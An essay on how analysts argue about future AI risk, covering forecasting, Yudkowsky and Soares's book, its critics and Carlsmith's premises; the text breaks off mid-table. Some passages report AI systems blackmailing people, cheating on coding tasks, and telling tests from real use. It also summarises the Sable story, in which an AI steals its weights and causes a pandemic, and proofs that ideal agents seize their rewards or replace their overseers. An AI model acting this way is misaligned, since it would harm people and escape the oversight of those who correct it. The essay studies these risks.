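# How analysts write credible arguments about AI systems that do not yet exist

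## The problem of arguing without a system to examine

Governments, AI companies, academics and independent writers all publish arguments about AI systems that nobody has built yet. They make claims about what these systems will be able to do, when they will arrive and what will follow. Some of the claims concern familiar subjects such as employment. The most disputed claims are that a future system could escape human control or cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People have debated how to make such arguments well since at least 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing defended making them in a paper on whether machines can think.

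Someone who doubts a claim about a bridge or a drug can usually test the bridge or drug, but nobody can yet test an AI system that will be built in 2035. Even existing systems are hard to test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research with contributions from over 100 experts, note that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so good test results may not predict how a model behaves outside the laboratory. Testing the gravest claims would be reckless. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, point out that we should not test whether AI would cause extinction unless we are already sure it cannot. Less direct experiments also tend to require building powerful AI, which adds to any existing risk.

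Past cases also help less than usual. An insurer estimates the chance of a house fire from how often fires occurred in a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Machines that outperform people at every intellectual task have no such reference class. Even when a track record exists, it can mislead if it is short. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine times without disaster, which helped engineers discount safety warnings before the tenth launch. If every flight had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, there would still have been about a 39% chance of nine safe flights in a row.

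Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Casper and colleagues argue that if this standard is set too high, policymakers will systematically neglect harms without precedent. How much proof an argument needs depends on the action proposed, and Casper and colleagues disagree less than it seems with the academics they criticise. Those academics want strong evidence before "highly committal" policy, while Casper and colleagues mainly want rules that would produce more evidence.

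### What an author can use instead

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defends theoretical prediction as a legitimate kind of evidence, pointing out that we do not need to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great harm. That is true, but the example is a favorable one because physicists had a well-tested theory of fission. Writers on future AI have no comparable theory and rely on weaker evidence.

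The best-known AI trend is the growth of the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that an AI completes at a given success rate. According to research cited by Bengio and colleagues, the horizon for software tasks at 80% success had reached about 30 minutes and was doubling roughly every seven months. If that continued, it would reach several days by 2030. But a trend line doesn't explain what causes the trend, so it can't show when the trend will change. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, suggest imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would survive. Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power on chips, does fairly well on this test, at least while industrial civilisation lasts. The economist Robin Hanson's attempt to date the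 next great transformation from the spacing of earlier ones (agriculture, industry) does badly, because a different climate or less European coal could have changed those dates greatly.

Researchers can study today's models under controlled conditions and look for early signs of the behaviour they fear, but the next system may differ in the respect that matters. In a small example from Bengio and colleagues, models improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, rather than gradually as the models grew.

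A formal model can show what follows from a set of assumptions without a system to examine, but a model simple enough to solve may leave out what is in dispute. Kovarik and colleagues give the example of Alice, who points a rocket straight at the Moon, and Bob, who says it will miss because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stands still cannot settle their disagreement, however precise it is about everything else. They then consider the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, ends in human extinction, and list the conditions a model must meet to help evaluate the usual argument for it. The AI must be able to take apart almost anything in its world, some outcomes must represent extinction, and the AI must have a way around the limits on it, such as copying itself or tampering with them. The real world meets all these conditions, but nobody can solve it. Toy problems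 and some kinds of poker are solvable but far too simple to meet the conditions. Kovarik and colleagues take no side on the hypothesis. They worry that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the danger if it is real, though they allow that smaller pieces of the question may be manageable.

Arguments by analogy are weak because the writer picks the precedent. The OECD drew up four scenarios of AI progress to 2030 for Bengio and colleagues, each with a historical parallel. It compared stalled progress to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off. It compared slowing progress to the discovery of antibiotics, continued progress to Moore's law, and accelerating progress to DNA sequencing. All four precedents are reasonable, but they point to different futures, so an analogy can help readers picture a scenario without showing that it is more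 likely than the others.

Experts disagree about how fast AI will advance, and those who publish predictions may not be representative. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues report, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that six years' worth of AI progress would soon happen in two. Superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments, gave 8%. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, suspects that people who thought AI was close were more likely to publish a prediction.

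Armstrong and colleagues repeat an earlier paper's mistaken claim that experts and non-experts predict similar dates for AI. The forecasting project AI Impacts, in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, traced the error to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded how people had reached their predictions, not who they were. A reanalysis of the same sparse data found that predictions differed considerably between groups of experts. Of the predictions by researchers working on human-level AI, 54% put its arrival 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers.

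### Turing and Good

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator puts typed questions to a human and a machine and has to say which is which. Computers already existed, and Turing expected readers to ask why not simply try the game on one of them. He replied that the question was whether "there are imaginable computers which would do well".

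Turing then wrote that he believed it would be possible, in about fifty years, to program a computer so that an average interrogator had no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. The computer would have a storage capacity of about 10⁹, some six thousand times that of the Manchester machine of his day. Turing saw no point in hiding such beliefs. He wrote that science does not simply move from one established fact to the next, and that a conjecture does no harm as long as the reader can tell it from a proved fact. He added that "conjectures are of great importance since they suggest useful lines of research."

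Along with his remark about conjectures, Turing made a prediction specific enough to test. He gave a date, a size of machine, a length of conversation and a pass mark, so anyone alive in 2000 could have checked whether he was right.

The statistician I. J. Good made a bolder argument. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

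Good writes that speculation has to be greatest at the start of any endeavour, and so "no apology is offered for the speculative nature of the present work". He opens his conclusions by noting that they are primarily his own opinions. In the first, he judges it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine will arrive within the twentieth century. He also notes that anyone designing a machine that recalls and learns faces the technical problem of estimating probabilities for events that have never occurred, a problem that applies to his own forecast too.

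The paper's one flaw as a model for later authors is that Good's hedges do not match the strength of his reasons. He writes that it "seems fairly probable" that a machine of human ability could become ultraintelligent at double the cost, but that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, a claim he supports with about one sentence. A general notice that everything is opinion does not help readers find the weak step.

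### The terms

A *conjecture* is a claim that its author presents as possible or likely while acknowledging that it lacks proof or direct evidence. A *forecast* is a claim about the future that is precise enough to check later, and it often includes a probability. Good's intelligence explosion is a conjecture. His statement about the twentieth century is close to a forecast, though people could disagree about which machine would count.

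The difference bears on a common complaint. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opposing views on AI risk, lays out the reasoning of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen premise by premise. Claims without testable hypotheses are closer to religion than to science, extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof, and the argument that AI will destroy humanity has neither tests nor proof. The complaint has real force against a conjecture with no date and no visible steps along the way. It has much less against an author who says what should happen by when. (A forecast of extinction does have the awkward feature that nobody will be around to mark it correct, so the earlier steps have to carry the test.)

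Armstrong and colleagues show that a patient reader can often find a testable claim in an argument that looks hopeless. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of a certain self-referring sentence about itself. It is unclear how to test this, but engineers can investigate the weaker underlying claim that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI.

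A *credence* is the probability a person gives to a claim. "More probable than not" expresses a credence above 50%. The century ended without an ultraintelligent machine, but one miss at a credence a little over 50% is almost no evidence about Good's judgement. Assessing his judgement requires measuring his *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often such claims come true. Of all the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely, about 70% happen. Measuring calibration takes a long list of settled forecasts, and no one has such a list for machines smarter than people. Even well-calibrated forecasts may not be useful. Someone who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning may be perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

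A *scenario* is a concrete, usually dated, account of one way the future could go. Writers differ on how much they claim when they present one. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in its *Workshop on the Use of Scenarios in the Sixth Assessment Report* (2023), describes scenarios as plausible and internally consistent, but not as predictions or forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues count them as conditional predictions, which state what will follow if certain things happen. A reader who mistakes one kind for the other will misjudge which claims the author is responsible for.

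Dates bring a further trap. The *mode* is the single most likely date, and the *median* is the date with half the probability on each side. Suppose a forecaster considers eleven arrival dates for some AI system, all equally weighted:

2028, 2029, 2029, 2029, 2031, 2033, 2036, 2040, 2048, 2060, 2090

The mode is 2029, which appears three times. The median is the sixth date, 2033. The average is about 2041 because the few distant dates raise it. Most beliefs about when AI will arrive are skewed this way, since a system cannot arrive before today but can always take longer. Our forecaster could honestly set a story in 2029, the most likely year, while believing there is a 7 in 11 chance that the system will not arrive by the end of that year. The scenario *AI 2027* used its authors' most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later.

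### Accurate, worthy of belief, believed

People who call an argument about AI "credible" may mean any of several things. *Accuracy* is whether the claim matches what happens. *Warranted credibility* is whether the argument deserves belief, given what the reader can check, such as its sources, its reasoning and its author's record. *Perceived credibility* is whether readers do believe it.

Weather forecasters had a similar confusion over the word "good". Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, found that it covered three separate properties: whether a forecast matches the forecaster's own judgement, whether it matches the weather, and whether it benefits the people who use it. A forecast can do well on one of these and badly on another, and that lesson applies here too, although only the second property corresponds to accuracy as defined above.

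The scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which launched the field of AI, expected quick progress. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider, later told AI researchers that their methods would hit serious obstacles. Dreyfus turned out to be nearer the truth, but he had less credibility, both warranted and perceived. Armstrong and colleagues judge that, by any reasonable measure available at the time, the Dartmouth predictions deserved more trust. Dreyfus's hostility to the field also reduced his influence within it.

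Analysts cannot know today whether a claim about a future AI system is accurate, but they can give readers good grounds for believing it. They do this in four main ways. Some reason from general principles about intelligence and goals to a firm conclusion. Others split the claim into steps, put a probability on each and multiply. Others write a scenario with specific dates and publish the model behind it. Still others think that no past data could support a number, so they grade the evidence for each risk instead of giving probabilities.

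## Arguing from general principles to a firm conclusion

People can sometimes be sure of an outcome without knowing how it will come about. A beginner who plays Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, will lose, though nobody can say in advance which moves will decide the game. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, apply this reasoning to AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They define a superintelligence as a system that outdoes every human at almost every mental task, and they claim that if anyone builds one with anything like today's methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die.

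### Easy calls and hard calls

The two authors divide predictions into "easy calls" and "hard calls". Predicting the winning lottery numbers is a hard call, but predicting that your ticket will lose is an easy one. Similarly, nobody can calculate where each molecule in a glass of hot water will go, but we can predict that an ice cube dropped into the glass will melt. In such easy cases, they write, "we know where almost all paths lead".

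In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, a mostly favourable review, Quirk searched the book for the phrase "easy call" and listed the results. They include human extinction from superhuman AI and the claim that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, though how it would do so is a hard call. They also include an easy call that proved wrong, which the authors offer as a ray of hope. In 1972 anyone would have predicted that the flight attendant Vesna Vulović would die when her airliner broke up in mid-air, but she survived.

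The certainty in these examples has different sources. A lottery in which players pick six numbers out of 49 has 13,983,816 possible combinations and only one wins, so simple arithmetic shows that any given ticket will almost certainly lose. Physicists can show that the arrangements of molecules in which the ice has melted vastly outnumber those in which it hasn't. Stockfish has such a long record of beating people that nobody needs a theory to predict it will win. Superintelligence has no record, and there is no agreed way to count the goals it might have.

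*Are you just pessimistic?*, a page of the book's online supplement, comes closest to counting possible outcomes. Its example is a prediction that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. A writer could invent hundreds of stories that end that way, but the outcome is so narrow that it won't happen unless something powerful steers the world towards it. The page argues that a future in which a superintelligence treats people well is narrow in the same way. AI companies are trying to steer towards that future, so the argument depends on showing that their methods can't achieve it.

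### From training methods to extinction

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) sets out the book's reasoning in order. The book first argues that nothing in physics reserves high intelligence for biological brains, that companies have strong financial reasons to build machines that surpass those brains, and that AI systems could take over much of the research. It concludes that someone will eventually build a superintelligence, but it gives no date.

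The book then explains why it describes AIs as "grown, not crafted". A language model contains hundreds of billions of numbers called weights. During training, a program works out for each weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the right answer more probable, and adjusts the weight accordingly. If w is the weight and L measures the model's error, each step replaces w with w − η(∂L/∂w), where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Engineers choose this rule and the data, but they do not write the procedures that end up in the weights and can't read them there.

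The authors also argue that any system trained to succeed at hard tasks will come to "want" things, because pursuing goals helps it succeed. They say Stockfish "wants" to win because it defends its pieces and sets traps, without claiming that it has feelings. But training selects for behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. In the online supplement they imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might end up preferring bright colours, smooth arm movements, or approving looks from its owner. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted, but they would lead to different behaviour once the AI was clever enough to find other ways of satisfying them.

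The authors think that keeping people alive is unlikely to be the most efficient way for the AI to get what it wants, whatever that is, because people use resources and might switch it off. Their deaths would be a side effect, without malice. Humanity would lose the conflict because the AI could think much faster, copy itself in minutes and discover weapons that nobody has thought of.

The last step in the argument is that engineers can safely test their methods only on an AI too weak to kill everyone. But the methods must work on the first AI that is strong enough to do so, because nobody could correct them if they failed.

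There are many ways a superintelligence might win, and it needs only one, so a critic who shows that one of them is implausible has achieved little. The argument as a whole is less forgiving. A reader who rejects the step about wanting, for example, no longer has this reason to accept the conclusion, whatever a superintelligence could do if it tried. (Soares has criticised attempts to put a probability on each such step and multiply them.)

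### The parables and the story of Sable

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is fiction. In the chapter on why training goes wrong, they count roughly 800 words of dialogue between two aliens watching Earth and more than 1,400 words about an invented company and its AI, "Mink". They run the AI company Mechanize and acknowledge that their critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world.

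Three further chapters tell the story of Sable, an AI that steals a copy of its own weights, starts a pandemic, improves itself into a superintelligence and covers the Earth with power plants. The authors present this as one of "many different ways the future could go," and they believe that all of them end in the same place once such a story begins. If so, readers who doubt the pandemic have not refuted the argument. Quirk worries that they will think they have, because the story is a series of hard predictions and the book is about easy ones.

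But some complaints about the story also apply to other routes. Kraus points out that Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, as soon as its training ends. Yet its makers do no real safety testing, governments have no meaningful rules, and nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague. If early accidents frightened people into tightening security or halting development, many routes might close at once. The authors respond in their supplement that "humanity isn't great at responding to shocks". That may be true, but it is a claim about politics and history, and no principle about intelligence or goals supports it.

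### Exploratory engineering

An older and more cautious way to reason about machines that nobody can build yet is to work out what known physical law would allow. The engineer Eric Drexler, known for work on machines built from individual molecules, named this "exploratory engineering". In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that physical law would allow someone to write the entire Encyclopaedia Britannica on the head of a pin, although nobody had the tools to do it. In 2007 Israeli scientists printed the whole Hebrew Bible on an area smaller than a pinhead.

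Drexler makes up for missing details with wide safety margins. If a rough calculation puts a part's breaking load at ten times its planned load, the part will still hold even if the calculation is off by a factor of five. The designer can also choose a clumsy design because it is easy to analyse. The result is a lower limit on what engineers could eventually do, not a forecast of what they will build or when.

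Yudkowsky and Soares consider it an easy prediction that if physics permits something, someone will eventually do it. Aeroplanes and nuclear weapons fit this rule. But American engineers did serious design work in the 1950s and 1960s on a spacecraft driven by nuclear explosions, and nobody has built one. The treaty that banned nuclear tests in space helped to end the project. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty to stop superintelligence, so they presumably accept that the rule has exceptions.

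The book's thesis also covers any superintelligence that anyone builds with roughly current methods, so a single exception would refute it. Drexler, by contrast, needs only one design that works and can choose the most convenient. His method is fairly well suited to showing that a superintelligence *could* defeat humanity, but not that it *would*. Quirk accepts the first claim and is less persuaded of the second.

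### Whether minds have laws

In *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Muehlhauser and Hibbard try to extend Drexler's method from physical devices to AI, which goes "a bit beyond" his original definition. They use AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, in place of physical law. AIXI considers every universe that a computer program could generate and favours the simpler ones, giving a program n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. It updates these weights as it makes observations, then chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run the original version, so they rely on variants that need only finite computation.

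Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau proved that several kinds of such agents would take direct control of their own inputs, much as rats in 1950s experiments kept pressing a lever that stimulated their brains and neglected to eat. Daniel Dewey showed that an agent dependent on people for its rewards would try to replace them with something more reliable.

These proofs are about machines that do not exist, but unlike physical laws, which apply to every machine, they apply only to agents that fit their definitions. Hibbard himself showed that an agent can avoid the rats' problem if it has some prior knowledge of its environment and judges outcomes using its own model of the world instead of a reward signal. Muehlhauser and Hibbard acknowledge that their models might never lead to useful designs, and they claim only that the models reveal safety problems. To use the proofs to predict how real AI systems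 will behave, someone would have to show that those systems resemble the agents in the proofs, and nobody has done so for language models.

In one of the interviews that *Why They Disagree* analyses, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes a bolder appeal to physics by comparing permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Thermodynamics rules out perpetual motion, but no known law rules out such control, so the comparison makes his claim seem more certain than it is. His argument also needs the premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. That premise is a much better reason for worry, but he left it unstated and the researchers had to infer it. Speakers in the interviews left about a third of their causal claims unstated.

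### Bostrom's doubts and the 2025 book's certainty

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also argued that a superintelligence could end humanity's control of its future, but his tone was much more tentative. In the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014) he writes, "Many of the points made in this book are probably wrong." He adds that he may have missed something important enough to overturn his conclusions. He also says he placed every "might" and "probably" deliberately, so he at least tries to show which claims are doubtful. I. J. Good had also warned readers that his paper was mostly opinion, but he then wrote "unquestionably" at its weakest step.

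Nick Bostrom says that many of the points in *Superintelligence* are probably wrong, and he insists that this is not false modesty. He published the book anyway because he thinks the alternatives are worse, in particular the common assumption that people can safely ignore the subject. His admission is less damaging than it sounds, because an author who makes 200 claims, each with a 90% chance of being right, should expect about 20 to be wrong. Readers still have to work out whether the errors are likely to be in the details or in the main argument.

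Yudkowsky and Soares barely hedge their main conclusion. They know that some readers will hear both hopeful and frightening stories and settle on a medium probability of disaster. In *Are you just pessimistic?* they answer that nobody can predict the future by counting the stories on each side. They say readers should examine the arguments instead, and they think those arguments point firmly to disaster.

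The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review* (2025), reports that MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully tested messages and might act if someone made the case without ambivalence. Other AI safety groups think a moderate tone keeps governments, companies and academics listening. Alexander notes that each side sincerely holds its position and also happens to believe that its own approach is better publicity.

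### Do the analogies carry too much weight?

The book relies heavily on a comparison between training and evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought out rich food, and their descendants invented ice cream, which no observer could have predicted. The book argues that AI developers similarly can't predict what a trained AI will want once it has more options.

Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection can change only the genome, which holds little information compared with a brain and nothing that a person learns during life. Training, by contrast, adjusts every weight directly. They think training is more like human learning, which is often predictable. For example, a child raised where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably agree. Kraus adds that evolution had no engineer to pause it, run tests and make changes.

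In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, MIRI researcher Max Harms answers a similar complaint from a philosophy blogger. He concedes that the main text doesn't fully explore the differences between evolution and training. But he says the authors also give simple direct arguments, and that they spend so many words on analogies because newcomers find these most useful.

The barn example supports Harms, since it doesn't mention evolution. It shows that several goals can fit the same training, but not that training usually produces the dangerous ones, which the thesis requires. The comparison with a child doesn't show this either, because a child learns with a human brain that already has human drives.

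The authors also compare the task to building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computers, which must all withstand conditions that are hard to test beforehand. Kraus credits them with admitting in the supplement that some comparisons make the problem look easier. They respond by listing ways superintelligence would be harder to handle than nuclear weapons, which Kraus points out is another analogy. Unlike nuclear weapons, which grew out of lethal explosives, today's AI grew out of fairly harmless chat assistants.

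### The charge that nobody can test it

Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that also makes predictions about earlier systems, and they say the book has none. They don't demand an actual hostile superintelligence as evidence. They compare the book's long chains of abstract reasoning about beings that do not exist to theology. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes a similar complaint, calling the case a "daisy chain of thought experiments".

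In the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases in which AI models blackmailed people, cheated on coding tasks or encouraged users' delusions, and they say this is what one would expect if AIs had alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and cheating are typical human behaviour, that such cases are rare, and that millions of people use AI every day without catching it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares consider friendly behaviour weak evidence, because companies train the models until they behave that way. Barnett and colleagues say the same reasoning would make a colleague who brings in homemade cookies a suspected poisoner. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because we have long experience of colleagues but none of superintelligence.

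Yudkowsky's general answer to the charge is that endpoints are easier to predict than the stages in between. That position is coherent, and a claim can be true even if nobody can test it early. But evidence that fits two theories equally well gives no reason to prefer either. If friendly chatbots are just as likely whether or not disaster is coming, they can neither raise nor lower confidence in disaster, so all of that confidence has to come from the argument.

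If the authors count bad behaviour as evidence for their theory, they must also count good behaviour as evidence against it. Suppose incidents like those on their list have a 90% chance of occurring if AIs have alien drives, and a 60% chance if AIs are easy to make nice. Seeing the incidents multiplies the odds in favour of alien drives by 1.5 (90 divided by 60). Seeing none would have multiplied them by 0.25 (10 divided by 40).

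Clara Collier makes a related complaint in *More Was Possible*. She worries about superintelligence too, but finds Yudkowsky's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". In 2006 he assumed that programmers would craft AI by hand, and concluded that it would have alien values. The 2025 book draws the same conclusion from the fact that engineers grow AI instead. Collier also objects that the book hardly argues for a fast takeoff, a rapid jump from below human ability to far above it. If AI improves gradually, people should have many chances to learn from mistakes.

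Yudkowsky replied to a draft of the review that the argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. Harms agrees in *Contra Collier on IABIED* and points out that Sable can't improve itself much until after humanity has lost control. Harms compares the situation to deflecting an asteroid, where earlier space missions would have taught us a lot but we would still have only one chance. The comparison answers Collier's point about the number of tries, but it leaves open how much the earlier experience would help.

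Dropping the assumption of a fast takeoff makes the thesis more plausible, because it assumes less. It also makes the thesis harder to test, because observers could have checked whether AI suddenly surpassed human ability.

Parts of the argument can still be tested against evidence. A review in the newsletter *Changing Lanes* objected that the book never establishes that a capable AI must want things. When republishing the review, the reviewer added that a new report from the AI company Anthropic suggested AIs might be starting to want things. Models grading transcripts gave positive grades about 74% of the time when told that a negative grade would get the transcript's author "punished", and 3% of the time when told that a positive grade would. The result doesn't show that the models have lasting goals of their own, but it shifted a critic's view of a step that Barnett and colleagues would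 call untestable.

### Does the confidence exceed the support?

Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told a journalist he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Kraus thinks this confidence is premature, because nobody knows how hard it is to give an AI safe goals, whether a hostile AI would win, or what people will do before one exists. For example, AI systems might help to solve the problem. The authors respond that any AI able to find a solution on its own would already be too dangerous to trust. Kraus thinks it is hard to rule out a system that is both capable enough to help and safe enough to use.

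The philosopher William MacAskill makes the same point in the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI's Rob Bensinger. The book's defenders say current safety research is relevant but insufficient. MacAskill asks how anyone can be so sure it will remain insufficient, even with help from advanced AI and extra time.

Harms replies that the book's thesis is a claim about what will happen, and that the authors are not telling readers how confident to be. Their own pessimism comes from years of failing to find solutions. Harms adds that a non-expert who finishes this short introduction as pessimistic as its authors is making a mistake, because no single book on a controversial subject should leave a reader extremely confident.

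This is a sensible reply, but it is also a large concession. In *Resources for Introduction*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the book is meant to be complete without the supplement and to contain their whole central case. If the core argument doesn't justify near certainty, the rest of their confidence comes from experience that readers can't inspect. They may be right to be so sure, but readers would still have good reason to be less sure. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010, but correctly adds that someone can be overconfident and still be right.

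For some decisions, the exact probability of disaster hardly matters. *Are you just pessimistic?* says that a 50% chance of disaster would be more than enough to justify an aggressive international response. But the probability does affect which response to choose. MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 10%, and favours many measures at once, including safety research and ways to slow AI development when it accelerates. Someone who is nearly certain that all such measures will fail has reason to put almost all their effort into a worldwide ban.

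## Stating confidence and splitting an argument into steps

An author who relies on private experience, as Yudkowsky and Soares partly do, can at least say so and tell readers how sure to be of each claim. *Reasoning Transparency* (Muehlhauser 2017) describes how the grantmaker Open Philanthropy wanted analysts to do this. Muehlhauser wants readers who finish an analysis to be able to answer "How should I update my view in response to this?" He recommends that authors open with a summary that links to the supporting sections, show which considerations matter most, and state how confident they are in each major claim and what support they have for it.

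Scientists already do some of this, such as describing their methods, sharing their data and declaring conflicts of interest. But Muehlhauser complains that many papers give little idea of how confident the authors are in their different claims, and that some cite an entire book without a page number. He also criticises his own report on carbohydrates and obesity for not making clear that randomised trials did the most to shape his conclusions.

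For example, in a report on insomnia treatments he wrote that he had found about 70 systematic reviews (papers that collect and assess the studies on a question) and added, "I think this is a fairly complete list." Readers can't tell whether that allows for three missing reviews or thirty. In a footnote he restated the claim, saying he was 70% confident that he had missed fewer than five reviews that appeared online before October 2015 and included at least five randomised trials of insomnia treatments. Readers can now tell which missing reviews would count against the claim and how likely he thought it was to be wrong.

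Authors can also say what kind of support they have for a claim. Muehlhauser lists several kinds, from careful study of papers the author is qualified to judge down to a vague impression from conversations. He once estimated that a better way of measuring sleep would cost $2 million to $20 million to develop, and told readers that the figures came from vague memories and could be wrong by a factor of ten.

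Admitting that an estimate is weak helps readers decide how much weight to give it, but doesn't make it more reliable. When Muehlhauser published probabilities that cows, chickens and other animals are conscious, he warned that he had little reason to think his judgements on the subject were well calibrated.

### Epistemic status notes and fixed scales

Writers on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites that host much of the debate about AI risk, often open with a short note, headed "epistemic status", on how confident they are and how much work went into the post. In a long comment under Muehlhauser's essay, a critic of the habit wrote two such notes for the same comment. The first mentions several hours of thought and over a decade of experience judging arguments online. In the second, the writer is tired, has spent only a few minutes on the subject and isn't an acknowledged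 expert. The critic thinks that such notes encourage readers to judge the author instead of the argument, and that authors will choose whatever makes them look good.

That complaint is fair for notes on mood and credentials, but much weaker for notes on what the author did. Muehlhauser, for example, began one rapid review by saying that he had spent less than an hour on it and had looked only at systematic reviews from one organisation. Readers couldn't have learned this from his conclusions, and they can use it to judge what he is likely to have missed.

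Readers can misunderstand words for probability. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. Kennedy approved the invasion, and it failed. The officer who wrote "fair chance" later said he had meant odds of three to one against.

Some institutions have responded by fixing what each word means. US intelligence analysts use "likely" for probabilities of 55 to 80%, while the IPCC uses it for 66 to 100%. An event with a 60% chance is therefore "likely" under the intelligence scale but not the IPCC's, so readers still need to know which scale applies.

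These scales are also too coarse for rare disasters. On the intelligence scale, an event with a probability of 1 to 5% has "almost no chance" of happening. Few people would use those words for a 5% chance that their house will burn down this year. An author who puts the risk of existential catastrophe at about 5% has good reason to give the number.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith assigned a probability to every step of his argument. He set a deadline of 2070 because he and many of his readers should expect to live to see whether the claims are true.

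He is concerned with AI systems that have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world. And they understand fairly accurately what they could gain by having power over people. He calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". His argument has six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true:

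1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
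6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

This method is called decomposition. If the vertical bar means "given that", the rule for combining the premises is

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5).

The running total starts at 65% and falls to 52%, 21%, 13.5%, 5.4% and finally 5.1%.

Carlsmith also gives his reasons for each number. His main doubt about premise 2 is that collections of specialised tools might do the work instead. On premise 3, he expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But engineers may only need a system that behaves well in the circumstances it meets, and training it against visible power-seeking might do much to achieve this. However, a system might pretend to be safe, or a company might release one it had doubts about because its rivals were doing the same. On premise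 5, he points out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, which is still very far from the end of human control.

He invites readers who disagree to find the premise they reject and replace its number. The first premise is the obvious one to change, because he chose 65% before most of the recent progress in AI. Changing it to 95% and leaving the rest alone raises the overall probability to about 7.5%.

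Small changes to several premises have a larger effect. The four lowest numbers are 40, 40, 65 and 65%. Suppose someone slightly more worried adds ten points to each:

0.75 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.95 ≈ 10.7%

That is more than double the original total. Taking ten points off each premise instead gives about 2.1%. Few people can tell whether their credence in a claim like premise 3 is 40% or 50%, so the total could easily range from 2% to 11% without any real change of opinion. Carlsmith saw this problem: he got about 40% with high but defensible inputs, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

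In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to over 10%. The note gives no new numbers for the premises, so readers can't see what changed his mind. That is a pity, because the report's great merit is that it shows how he reached the original figure.

### What the superforecasters answered

The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report and estimate the probabilities of the same premises. Twenty-one of them worked alone in 2022, then discussed their answers with other superforecasters on a shared platform. The group made its final updates in May 2023. The group figures are medians.

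| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
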